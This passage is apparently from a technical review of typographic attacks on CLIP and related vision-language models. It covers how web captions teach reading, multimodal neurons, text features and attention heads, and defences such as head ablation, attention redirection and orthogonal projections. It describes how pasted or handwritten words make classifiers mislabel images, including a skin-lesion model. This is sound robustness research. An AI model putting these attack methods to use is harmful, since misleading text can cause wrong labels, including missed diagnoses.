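In the pasted-caption experiment, Maini and colleagues also found that a model easily ignored pasted text unless some training images could be matched to their captions only by reading. They therefore put 90,000 such images into the starting set. Photographs that showed the right object with its title pasted on did too little to train the model to read, even though the captions repeated the title. The training run was short, and they give no figures for the version without the text-only images.

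Goh and colleagues' observations about languages also fit the caption account. OpenAI had filtered CLIP's training data to English, but one unit in the image encoder responded to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no case of the model connecting a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. It could identify writing as Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, and units for the corresponding regions responded to it.

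CLIP did not learn Japanese words, as expected if models learn to read from captions that repeat the text in images, because English captions rarely repeat Japanese characters. If seeing signs beside objects were enough, photographs of Japanese shops should have taught it some. CLIP does seem to have learned from co-occurrence that Japanese writing goes with Japan. The evidence is not decisive, because the training data may have contained too few photographs of this kind. Goh and colleagues also suggested that other Latin-script languages may be easier to learn from a little data once a model knows the alphabet.

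The evidence suggests that models learn to read mainly from captions that repeat the words shown in an image. Familiar associations probably also affect how a model interprets written text. For example, "$$$" could make CLIP label a dog as a piggy bank, even though few captions of piggy banks are likely to contain that string.

### Newer encoders and cleaner captions

SigLIP 2 has a larger and more varied training set than CLIP, but its captions still come from the web. Google trained it on 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the descriptions that web pages attach to images (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). The texts cover 109 languages, though 90% of the pairs come from English pages. Training also included a temporary component that had to write captions, a technique that earlier work had found to improve text reading. The training therefore further encourages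 the encoder to read, and SigLIP 2 still follows the word when a colour word is printed in a different colour. Teker and colleagues found that it identified the ink colour in only 5–6% of these images, compared with about 20% for CLIP.

Multilingual training may help models resist misleading notes. In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, a multilingual version of the first SigLIP scored 89.7% on SCAM's handwritten notes, while the standard version of the same size scored 81.0%. Since all the notes were in English, the multilingual model may simply have had less practice with English words. The benefit was much smaller for OpenCLIP, where a model trained on LAION's multilingual collection scored 76.8% and a similar one trained on the English part scored 75.5%.

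A multilingual image encoder does not necessarily read non-English text better. In *Înţelegi Româneşte?* (2026), a study of chat models for Romanian, the version using OpenAI's CLIP did far better on documents and text reading than the versions using SigLIP or SigLIP 2. SigLIP may therefore resist misleading notes partly because it reads small print less well.

There is little evidence on *recaptioning*, in which a model rewrites web captions before training. Westerhoff and colleagues tested a version of Meta's MetaCLIP labelled "altogether", which is also the name of a Meta method for rewriting alt-texts. It scored 66.6% on the handwritten notes and 52.9% on the digital ones, while the ordinary version of the same size scored 62.3% and 43.4%. If the label refers to that method, recaptioning helped, but much less than removing images with text did in Apple's experiment.

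A cleaner caption may still be a parrot caption, one that repeats the text in the image. One description in LAION-2B begins "Text reads: how to create healthy habits for swim parents" and then transcribes a second text box. The description is accurate, but a model can match it to the image just by reading the text.

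## Neurons that respond to both a thing and its written name

Captions that repeat printed words reward CLIP for reading, but for the letters "iPod" to count as evidence for an iPod, they must also change the image's embedding in much the same way as a picture of one would. Goh and colleagues found parts of the image encoder that work like this. A layer of the encoder consists of thousands of *units*, or artificial neurons, each of which produces a number, its *activation*, for every image. Some units, which the researchers called *multimodal neurons*, had high activations for photographs of a thing, drawings of it and images of its written name.

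Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that the model was learning to read. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov then came across the first multimodal neuron, a unit that responds to Spider-Man, while looking through the images that activated each unit most.

### How the researchers found them

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models, mainly a mid-sized ResNet. For each unit, they collected the images from a large dataset that activated it most. They also rendered English dictionary words as images and recorded which words activated the unit most, which tests its response to writing when no object is shown.

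Their other tool was *feature visualisation*. A program starts with an image and repeatedly changes its pixels in whatever direction raises the unit's activation, until the image shows what the unit responds to. If a unit responds to several kinds of image, the result is often a jumble, so the researchers steered the program towards one kind at a time, such as faces, logos or text. They split the network into its early layers, g, and the later layers that lead to the unit, f. On the early layers they trained a simple classifier with weights w to recognise, say, images of text. The program then looked for an image x that maximised

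f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

The left-hand term is the unit's activation. The right-hand term multiplies each early activation by its effect on the unit (⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication), so text-like features increase this term only if they also excite the unit. Visualisation could produce words that the researchers didn't know. For a unit that responded to South Africa, it produced "Imbewu", the name of a South African television drama.

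The researchers judged 76% of a sample of 50 units in this layer interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each recognisable on its own, and 6% remained unexplained. The sample is small, and the people judging the units had also built the tools.

The images that activate a unit most strongly can also mislead about what it responds to. For a few units, Goh and colleagues therefore sampled images across the whole range of activations, and a person sorted them into categories without seeing the activations. They sorted about 650 images for a unit that responded to Donald Trump, and more than 90% of those with activations over 30 standard deviations above zero had to do with him. A very high activation is therefore a reliable sign that an image has to do with Trump, but this doesn't show that the unit responds to every picture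 of him.

### What the units respond to

CLIP's spider unit responds to photographs of spiders, Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings and the written word "spider". Another CLIP unit responds to the colour yellow and to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The finance unit responds to piggy banks, "$$$" and the words "price" and "cheap". By contrast, a person-detecting unit in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

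As "banana" and "cheap" show, these units cover a topic more than a single object. They also respond, though more weakly, to things associated with their main subject. A unit for Barack Obama, for instance, responds to Michelle Obama too. This is why misleading text can work without naming the wrong answer.

Goh and colleagues also found *typographic neurons*, which respond to letter patterns rather than to the meaning of the text. One detects the ending "-ing", and its activation falls roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to produce that ending. It still responds when the font size changes or the text is rotated. The researchers suspect that such neurons help the model represent words it can't fully read.

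The layer as a whole also mixes spelling with meaning. The researchers took the activations for a picture of each word and subtracted the average over all words, to remove what all pictures of black text on white have in common. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" then included "Gaming" and "Nintendo", but also "Box" and "Lightbox". Some single units respond to things whose names seem to share only some letters, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. A written word can therefore move the embedding towards things that merely have similar names.

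### How an excited unit changes the label

To connect the units to CLIP's answers, Goh and colleagues used an approximate formula for the similarity between an image and a caption:

s ≈ xᵀ W t / ( ‖x‖ ‖t‖ )

Here x is the list of activations in the last convolutional layer, t is the caption's embedding, and W is a fixed matrix that links the two. For a given caption, W t contains one weight for each unit. The numerator is therefore the sum of the units' activations, each multiplied by its weight, as in a linear probe.

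Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.25 to the dog caption and 0.18 to the piggy bank caption. Writing "$$$" on the photograph activates the finance unit, which has a large weight for "piggy bank" and almost none for "dog". The piggy bank's score rises by 0.09 to 0.27, while the dog's stays at 0.25. With CLIP's scale of 100, the odds are about 7 to 1 in favor of the piggy bank. The extra activation also increases ‖x‖, but that lowers both scores in the same proportion and can't change which is higher.

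If the writing had excited the finance unit only half as much, the piggy bank would have reached 0.225 and the dog would have won by about 12 to 1. The unit's link to piggy banks and dollar signs is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on how strongly the writing excites the unit compared with how strongly the dog excites its own units. Those strengths are inputs to the formula, which does not explain them.

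The formula also leaves out CLIP's attention layer, which may matter a great deal. In CLIP's ResNets, this layer sets how much each region of the image counts before the image is reduced to one embedding. Goh and colleagues ignored it to get a simple sum, and acknowledged that the approximation was somewhat extreme. If the layer gives more weight to regions with writing, the formula misses the advantage this gives the word over the object.

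### The comparison with cells in the human brain

The researchers took the idea of a multimodal neuron from neuroscience. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings of single cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory, made through electrodes implanted in people with epilepsy. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry (including some in costume), sketches of her and her written name, but not to other names.

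The spider unit is strikingly similar to the Halle Berry neuron, but it also responds to words other than "spider". CLIP's units respond more weakly to associated things, which makes them less specific than a "grandmother neuron", a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Some neuroscientists call cells like the Halle Berry one *concept neurons*, but Goh and colleagues avoided the term because it might lead people to read too much into CLIP's units. They preferred to compare the units to topics.

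"Multimodal" also has a narrower meaning in CLIP, because the image encoder receives only pixels and a written name reaches it as a picture. Quiroga later studied cells that also respond when a person hears the name. The closest equivalent in CLIP is the match between the image encoder and the separate text encoder.

The comparison also gives reason to doubt that shared units alone explain the mistakes. People seem to have cells that respond both to a person and to that person's written name, but they don't mistake a stranger wearing a "Halle Berry" name tag for the actress. Something else must determine how much the written name counts.

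### What the 2021 experiments showed about causes

Adding words to photographs changed CLIP's answers, so the words caused the errors. Showing that they did so through multimodal neurons is harder. The best evidence is that researchers found some of the successful attacks, such as "$$$", by studying these neurons.

But others, including "iPod", "pizza" and "rifle", came from trying category names without first identifying a responsible unit. CLIP also doesn't need a separate unit for a concept to recognise it. OpenAI's researchers noted that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, yet they found no San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information was spread over many units. The same could be true of many written words.

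Goh and colleagues did intervene on some units. For each word in a set of emotion words, they used the formula to find the unit that contributed most. They then ran a blank image through the model, raised that unit's activation, and confirmed that the matching caption's score increased. This shows that a single unit can raise a caption's score, but the blank image contained no object to compete with it.

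They did not report the reverse test, which would be to switch off the finance unit for a dog labelled "$$$" and see whether CLIP recognised the dog again. They also did not compare writing with pictures of the same size. If a small picture of a piggy bank pasted on the dog misled CLIP as often as "$$$" did, the error would come mainly from the presence of a second object in the scene. If the writing misled CLIP much more often, text must have some extra influence, plausibly from training on captions that repeat visible words.

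### Text units in colour-word tests

Colour words make it easier to compare a unit's response to a word with its response to the thing it names, because a colour can appear as a word, as ink or as a background. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, generated 495,000 images for a CLIP model with a ResNet image encoder. They combined 11 colour names with ten other ink colours and nine background colours, varying the font, size and position across 500 versions of each combination.

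On a white background, CLIP gave the written colour for 81.1% of the images and the ink colour for 16.7%. On coloured backgrounds, it gave the written colour for 59.5%, the background colour for 38% and the ink colour for only 2.35%. The difference is probably partly because CLIP rarely answers "white", "grey" or "black" when another colour is present, so it seldom picks a white background over the ink. Across five caption wordings, from "The word is written in … font" to "The text says …", CLIP still gave the written colour for about 60% to 85% of the images and the ink colour for at most 2.4%.

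To see what individual units responded to, the researchers took the images that excited each unit most and calculated

f(c) = (sum of activations on images with colour label c) / (sum of activations on all these images)

A unit with a high value for the word "red", regardless of ink colour, counted as a colour-word unit. If it also had high values for red ink and red backgrounds, it counted as a multimodal colour unit. Other units responded to a colour wherever it appeared, or to any word at all. The researchers excluded units whose highest activation on these images was less than half their highest on ImageNet.

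Many units responded to text, especially in the deepest layers. Fewer responded to both a colour and its written name. These multimodal units appeared in shallower layers, whereas earlier studies had found multimodal units only in deep layers. Arias and colleagues attribute this to colour being a simple visual property. But units in shallow layers receive input from only a small part of the image, so some may respond to fragments of letters rather than the whole word. Showing them other words with the same letters would test this.

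The large number of text units near CLIP's output is consistent with its preference for the written word, but doesn't prove that these units cause the preference. Arias and colleagues did not switch any of them off, and a few units with large weights could matter more than many with small ones. They also suggest that CLIP lost some colour-sensitive units when its training moved from ImageNet to captions. This can't be right, because OpenAI trained CLIP on captions from the start.

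### Text features in vision transformers

Many CLIP models are vision transformers, and their single units are much harder to interpret than those of the ResNets that Goh and colleagues studied. In a ViT-B/32, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found that single units typically responded to a mix of unrelated images. Researchers now often use a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of *features*, with only a few active for any one input. The layer's activations x become

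x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each v is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, b is a constant and ε is the error that remains.

Sparse features are more specific than raw units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) scored the raw units and sparse features of a ViT-L/14 by how similar the images that excite each one are to each other. The best raw unit scored 0.01, whereas the best sparse features scored between 0.57 and 1. When 71 participants judged which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, their judgments matched the score 79% of the time.

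The gap may make the raw units look less meaningful than they are, because nearly all of them had almost the same score. That would happen if each unit were mildly active for most images, because its score would then be close to the average similarity of any two pictures. Pach and colleagues didn't look specifically at written words, so their results support the method but don't show how CLIP represents text.

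Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, did find sparse features for text. In a ViT-L/14, some responded to image captions, to watermarks, or to the letter O and the number 0, much like the typographic neurons in the ResNet. The researchers also measured how much each feature contributes to a caption's score. They estimated how far the similarity s would fall if the feature's activation a were set to zero:

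contribution ≈ a · k · [ cos(v, t) − s · cos(v, x) ]

Here v and x are the feature and the image after the model's final projection, t is the caption's embedding, and k is a positive scaling factor. A feature counts for more when it is highly active and points towards the caption, and for less when the image already matches the caption well and the feature points in the same direction as the image.

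The researchers checked these estimates by removing features one at a time, starting with those that seemed most important, and measuring how fast the similarity to the correct caption fell. Ranking features by activation alone worked poorly. In the two largest models, some highly active features appeared to contribute nothing to the caption's score or even to lower it. So a unit's strong reaction to a word is not enough to show that it changes the label.

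Dreyer and colleagues then looked for features that contributed unusually strongly to a wrong category in ordinary ImageNet photographs. They found 232 cases, of which 21 came from text visible in the image. Far more came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", or from compound names such as "Egyptian cat". So written words mislead CLIP even when nobody has added them on purpose.

Joseph and colleagues switched text features off. To find these features, they compared ImageNet photographs with and without an added misleading word, and picked out features that were much more active when the word was present, along with features pointing in similar directions. They selected 495 of the 49,152 features in the last layer, about 1%. Setting them to zero raised accuracy on three collections of misleadingly labelled images by 4 to 25 percentage points, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell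 by 0.7 points.

This is stronger causal evidence than the 2021 study had, and it complicates the shared-unit account. If misleading words worked mainly through units that CLIP also needs to recognise objects, switching those units off should have noticeably impaired ordinary object recognition. The loss was small, which suggests that much of a word's influence passes through features that respond mostly to text. These features could still push the embedding towards the same captions as a picture of the object would, so the word and the object might share a direction in the embedding without sharing many units.

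Liu and colleagues also found that the late layers of larger vision transformers separate text features from object features. They trained a separate encoder on the output of each attention head, a part of the network that copies information between image patches. Object features responded to images that looked alike, such as a group of Siamese cats, while text features responded to images that had little in common except similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Some heads contained mostly text features, and suppressing them made CLIP better at recognising mislabelled objects.

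However, their method of telling the features apart could miss multimodal ones. It relies partly on how similar CLIP itself rates a feature's images, and CLIP may well rate a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider" as similar. The method could then misclassify a feature that responds to both as an object feature.

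## The attention heads that carry written words into the image summary

CLIP's vision transformer computes an image's embedding from the *class token*, an extra position beside the image patches that gathers information from all of them. CLIP discards the patches' own vectors after the last layer, so a written word can affect the label only if information about it reaches the class token.

The class token starts out identical for every image and changes layer by layer. In each layer, an attention head gives every position, including the class token itself, a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds a weighted average of those positions to the class token:

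new class token = old class token + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕⱼ · vₕⱼ

Here aₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives position j, and vₕⱼ is the vector the head computes from that position. The rest of each layer, a small network called the MLP, works on each position separately, so a written word has to pass through attention heads to affect the label.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this route in five OpenCLIP models, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, and then switched off the heads responsible as a defence.

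### When the word reaches the class token

The researchers wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on each photograph in ImageNet-100, a dataset with 100 categories. At every layer they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word. Linear probes are so simple that they succeed only if the class token already holds the information in an easily readable form.

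The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the network. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all five models. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP steps tended to lower it. Hufe and colleagues therefore searched only the attention heads for the components that carry written words into the image summary.

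A probe that scores 99% shows that the class token contains information about the word, but not that CLIP uses that information when comparing the image with captions. The probe also had only 100 words to distinguish, and it could learn to do that from their letter shapes, without any information about their meaning.

### Scoring the heads

To find out which heads bring the word in, the researchers added text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that had contained almost none, so that it fell on the two lowest rows of patches. They then calculated a *typographic attention score* for each head:

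T = Σₓ [ Σₜ 1(t) · Aₜ(x) / Σₜ Aₜ(x) ]

Aₜ(x) is the head's attention weight from the class token to patch t of image x, and 1(t) is 1 for patches with text and 0 for the others. The fraction is the share of the head's attention to image patches that goes to those with text, and the score sums this share over all images. Suppose that, for one image, a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the class token, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.1 to the other patches. Its share for that image is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

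In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve quickly only after the layers that contain these heads. The other four models showed a similar correspondence.

Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that attends mostly to the bottom edge of any picture would also score well. The score also leaves out the weight that a head gives the class token itself, so a head that put 99% of its weight there could still score 75%. The score is therefore better for shortlisting heads than for proving that they matter.

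### Switching heads off one at a time

Hufe and colleagues therefore tested the heads in order of their scores. Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero, while leaving everything it writes to the image patches alone. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take the highest-scoring head not yet tried and switch it off, along with those already removed.
2. If accuracy on the images with misleading words does not improve, switch the head back on and go to the next. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
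3. If accuracy does improve, check the clean images. Stop if accuracy on them is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, and otherwise keep the head switched off.

This removed from 8 heads in ViT-B to 29 in ViT-L and ViT-G. The researchers calculate that this is at most 10.1% of a model's heads, but the true maximum is probably lower because their totals imply 12 heads per layer for every model, and the four larger ones have 16. With 16, the share for ViT-L would be about 7.6%.

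### Turning the attention away from the text

The procedure shows that removing these heads helps. To test more directly whether the heads carry the word, Hufe and colleagues varied how much each one drew from the picture. They set the class token's attention to itself to α and rescaled its attention to the patches so that it summed to 1 − α, keeping the proportions between patches the same. In the example above, raising α from 0.6 to 0.8 would halve the weight on the text, from 0.3 to 0.15, and at α = 1 the head would pass on nothing from the picture.

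The misleading words had less influence as α rose and more as it fell. One figure caption has this reversed, but the equation and main text agree on the direction given here. In the paper's example, the original model gave a picture of a firearm with a misleading word on it a 96.8% probability of being a banana. With the heads' attention turned away from the patches, the model gave "firearm" a 75.4% probability.

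The heads seem to do something like this by themselves. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B, in layer 6 (numbered 0 to 11), attended more to the patches when a picture contained writing and more to the class token when it didn't. On the supposedly clean photographs, its attention to the patches fell into two clusters, and the higher one contained images with watermarks and copyright tags. The head's attention to the patches separated images with added words from clean ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

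### What the edit gains and costs

The table shows zero-shot accuracy before and after the edit. RTA-100 is the set of 1,000 images with misleading notes.

| Image encoder | Heads switched off | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100 with a wrong word | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 56.3% → 68.3% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 74.4% → 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 54.4% → 71.0% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 79.8% → 79.5% |
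| ViT-H | 24 | 53.1% → 68.3% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 83.7% → 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 50.0% → 62.0% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 83.2% → 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.0% → 72.9% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 85.1% → 84.7% |

The gains don't grow or shrink steadily with model size. On ImageNet-100, the edit recovered a little over 70% of the accuracy lost to the added words in four of the models, and 60% in ViT-G. It also worked on images that weren't used to choose the heads. Accuracy rose by 20 to 29 points on photographs of food with the wrong dish written on them, and by 9 to 31 points on two small sets of photographs with real sticky notes. The 31-point gain, for ViT-B, comes from a set of only 180 photographs. Accuracy on aircraft types, which CLIP classifies poorly even without added words, rose by 3 to 16 points.

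Accuracy on clean images mostly fell by less than one point. The exception was ViT-L, which lost 1.2 points on food and 1.7 on aircraft. The stopping rule checked only ImageNet-100, so it couldn't detect losses on other datasets.

Hufe and colleagues don't report whether switching off a random set of heads would have had the same effect. Liu and colleagues tested this in their November 2026 study, with heads they had selected by a different method. For each of the same five models, they drew 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as their own selection. Removing random sets changed accuracy on images with misleading words by between −5 and +8 points on average, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 4 to 12 points. Removing the selected heads raised accuracy on images with misleading words by 13 to 23 points. A few random sets raised it by as much as 16 points, so a single random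 set would have been a poor control.

The edited models also read worse. When matching pictures of words to a short list of candidates, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. Hufe and colleagues recommend these "dyslexic" models only where being misled by text is a greater danger than failing to read it. Since the edited ViT-H still gets half the words right, it must have other routes for carrying them into the image summary.

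A cruder defence supports this. The researchers ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found before passing the picture to the unedited model. This beat the edit at every model size, by 11 points in ViT-G (79.6% against 68.8%). Blurring can hide part of the object but can't help CLIP recognise it, so most of that gap probably comes from words that still get through the remaining heads in the edited model. But the edit adds no computation when the model runs, whereas the detector has to process every image. The edit also did better than Defense-Prefix, a learned addition to the captions, on two of three collections of real notes.

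Hufe and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the edit. They consider such a test infeasible because written words can't be optimised with gradients the way pixel changes can. That conclusion seems hasty, since an attacker could try many words, fonts and sizes and keep whatever still works.

### Misleading words on skin lesions

The researchers also tried the method on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L that classifies photographs of skin lesions, where a wrong label might mean a missed cancer. They added the name of a wrong diagnosis to the images and used one dataset, ISIC2019, to choose which heads to remove.

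On ISIC2019 itself, the words lowered accuracy at telling benign from malignant lesions from 77.8% to 55.2%, and the edit raised it to 70.9%. On a separate melanoma collection, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit recovered 19.3 of the 22 points lost. This second result is better evidence because those images weren't used to choose the heads. On two harder collections with seven or eight diagnoses, accuracy fell by 12 and 16 points, and the edit recovered 7 and 5 of them.

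Accuracy on the clean lesion images changed by half a point or less on three collections and rose by 4.5 points on the fourth, HAM10k. The researchers don't explain the rise. The experiment shows that a specialised medical model inherits the weakness, but because the attacks were digital text, it gives little evidence about how often misleading writing turns up in a clinic.

### Another way to find the heads

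A head can pay attention to a patch without passing on much of what is in it. In July 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, proposed a score that takes account of both. They treat a direction u in the space of a head's output as a possible concept, and measure how strongly the output points that way:

F(u) = Σⱼ aⱼ · Vⱼ(u)

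Vⱼ(u) is how far the vector from patch j points along u. They then ask how F would change if the head paid slightly more attention to patch j, whose raw attention score, before the softmax, is sⱼ:

∂F/∂sⱼ = aⱼ · ( Vⱼ(u) − F(u) )

The result is large and positive when the patch already gets attention and carries more of the concept than the head's average output does. Their *text attribution score* compares the average positive result on text patches, M₊, with the average on the other patches, M₋:

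score = M₊ / (M₊ + M₋)

A score near 1 means the head's output depends mainly on text. Finding meaningful directions usually requires training a sparse autoencoder, but Liu and colleagues draw many random directions and average their scores. A head works with far fewer numbers than the whole layer, so a random direction is more likely to line up with something meaningful.

Because of the averaging, the search for concepts may matter less than the method's name implies. Over random directions, the positive part of aⱼ · (Vⱼ − F) is on average proportional to the attention aⱼ times the distance between the patch's vector Vⱼ and the head's output F. The score is then roughly attention multiplied by how distinctive the patch's contribution is, which would still be an improvement on attention alone.

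Heads that score more than one standard deviation above their layer's average count as text heads, and the researchers redirect all of these heads' attention to the class token, as in the α = 1 test. The search needs 1,280 images with text added at the margins, requires no category labels, and takes under a minute per model. In ViT-H, it picked 15 heads at the standard threshold, and redirecting their attention raised accuracy on RTA-100 to 76.3%, compared with 68.3% for Dyslexify's 24 heads.

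Averaged over all five models, the July method scored 71.7% on RTA-100, against 68.5% for Dyslexify's published results. Both had a clean accuracy of 81.0%. The advantage comes from the three largest models. On ViT-L, Dyslexify did better on two of the three collections of notes.

### Editing the encoder of a chat model

Hufe and colleagues note that their method is limited because chat models such as LLaVA also use the patch vectors, which still encode the letters after the edit.

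Liu and colleagues tried to get around this in three families of chat models, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.5. Many chat models' encoders have no class token, so the researchers scored the heads using the first patch, in the top left corner, instead. They then set the selected heads' output to zero at every position. On RIO-Bench, a set of questions about pictures with misleading words, average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points in the Qwen models and 1.5 to 1.7 in Gemma, and hardly changed in InternVL. The July paper calls these gains substantial, but they are much smaller than the gains of at least 12 points that the same method produced for every classifier on RTA-100.

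Even the small gains may not depend on which heads are removed. In the November follow-up, Liu and colleagues removed the same number of random heads from the same layers of Gemma-3 12B, and this helped about as much on the easy and medium questions. Removing the selected heads worked better only on the hardest questions, where the model scored 46.9%, compared with 46.0% with random heads removed and 46.7% unedited. The researchers therefore do not claim that their selection is better in chat models.

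The language model can also read text directly from the image patches. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that masking 20 text-reading heads in the language model of Qwen2-VL-7B lowered the model's score on questions about scanned documents from 76.3 to 59.7, while masking random heads barely changed it. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that these heads partly overlap with the ones that copy typed text.

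### Do the methods agree about where reading happens?

Both methods place the transfer of written words in the later part of the image encoder, but they don't clearly agree on which heads do it. Hufe and colleagues searched every layer, and their top head in ViT-B is in the middle of the network. Liu and colleagues edited only heads in the last fifth of the layers, so their results can't confirm that head. They did plot scores for the whole second half of two models. Text heads were spread fairly evenly across that half in ViT-B, which fits Hufe and colleagues' result, but ViT-H had a gap between layers 22 and 26.

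Neither paper reports how many heads appear in both selections. On ViT-B, the two edits gave almost the same accuracy on RTA-100, 68.7% and 68.3%, even though at least one of Dyslexify's heads lies outside the layers that the July study edited.

Heads may divide the work of carrying written words into the image summary in a way that no single ranking captures well. In the November study, one head in the last layer of ViT-B responded to the word "pot" on a picture of a melon but only partly to "cauliflower" on a picture of a boar, and a head in the layer before did the reverse. Liu and colleagues also switched off the late heads one at a time to see how much that helped. The rankings they tested, from several scoring methods, correlated with these measured effects at only about 0.1 to 0.7.

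When the November study replaced real words with scrambled characters, the ranking of heads stayed almost the same in ViT-B (a correlation of 0.98) and changed more in ViT-H (0.79). The heads evidently respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms real words. In ViT-B, replacing the text with a blank border gave a ranking that predicted the heads' effects about as well, so some of its "text heads" may be attending to the edges of pictures. Dyslexify's score has the same weakness, because its text was always at the bottom of the image.

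A word's meaning may be encoded even later. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) compared pairs of words that look different but mean the same with pairs that look alike but differ in meaning. Models separated the words clearly by meaning only in the final block, and most of the improvement in the later layers before that came from telling spellings apart. If this holds for the OpenCLIP models too, the heads in the middle of the network carry little more than a word's shape, which would help explain why editing only the last fifth of the layers is enough.

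## Separating written words from objects in CLIP's embedding space

After the last layer, CLIP converts the class token into the embedding that it compares with captions. If written words and objects occupy different directions in the embedding space, a single matrix multiplication can remove information about the words without affecting information about the objects, but if they share directions, removing one damages the other.

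### Matching a word to photographs and to its spelling

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested whether CLIP's image encoder alone could match photographs to written words. They made pictures of category names, such as the word "playground" on a white background, and matched each photograph to the word picture with the most similar embedding. CLIP picked the right word for 15.58% of the photographs in Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories, and for 10.58% of those in ImageNet. Guessing would score about 0.27% and 0.1% (the paper's table has these two figures swapped). With text captions instead of word pictures, the same model, ViT-B/32, scored 37.25% and 56.72%.

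OpenAI never trained the encoder to compare one image with another, and the letters of "playground" look nothing like a slide or a swing. The encoder must therefore place the word and the scene near each other because of what the word means, which suggests that written words and scenes are entangled in its embedding space. Some matches may have a simpler cause, because the researchers did not remove photographs in which the category's name appears, for example on a shop's sign.

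Their second test used pictures of letter strings instead of photographs. CLIP had to match each picture to the same string as typed text, out of 20,000 candidates. It succeeded for 76.38% of real words and 61.77% of nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. The nonsense strings have no meaning, and CLIP had almost certainly never seen most of them, so it must have matched them by their letters. This suggests that CLIP can recognize spelling without relying on meaning. Its advantage of about 15 points on real words could come from their meaning or just from familiar letter sequences.

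Both results can be true of the same embedding if some directions encode letters and others encode meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues searched for such directions to test this.

### Learning which directions to keep

The method left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix W that maps its 512-number embeddings to shorter ones. Each training example consisted of an ImageNet photograph, a caption naming its category, a picture of a random word, the same word as typed text, and the photograph with that word added. Half of the words were nonsense strings.

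The five parts give six pairs that the training can pull together or push apart. Three concern the object:

- the photograph and its caption
- the photograph with the added word and the same caption
- the photograph with and without the word

The other three concern the writing:

- the word picture and the typed word
- the photograph with the added word and the word picture
- the photograph with the added word and the typed word

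Each pair has its own loss, the same kind of contrastive penalty that OpenAI used to train CLIP. The researchers trained two versions of W with opposite aims:

L(learn to spell) = writing losses − object losses + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

L(forget to spell) = object losses − writing losses + γ‖I − WWᵀ‖

Subtracting a loss trains the matrix to make that pair hard to match. Using all six losses did not work best, so each final version keeps the three losses it should minimize and only one that it should maximize.

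The last term keeps W close to orthogonal. I is the identity matrix, and γ, the term's weight, was 0.5. The term is zero when the rows of W are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Such a matrix can discard directions but can't stretch or squeeze the ones it keeps, so it can only use separation that CLIP's embedding already contains.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a projection does. Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is positive for apples and negative for iPods, and the second is negative for the written word "apple" and positive for the written word "iPod". Captions have to match both pictures and written names, so the apple caption is (0.6, −0.8) and the iPod caption is (−0.6, 0.8). A plain photograph of an apple, at (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the apple caption and −0.6 to the iPod caption. Sticking a note that reads "iPod" on the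 apple moves the photograph to (1, 1.5), where the similarities are −0.33 and 0.33, so CLIP classifies the image as an iPod.

The forgetting projection W = (1 0) keeps only the first number. The photograph becomes 1, the apple caption 0.6 and the iPod caption −0.6, so the photograph again matches the apple caption. The spelling projection W = (0 1) keeps only the second number, and the photograph matches "iPod", the word written on the note.

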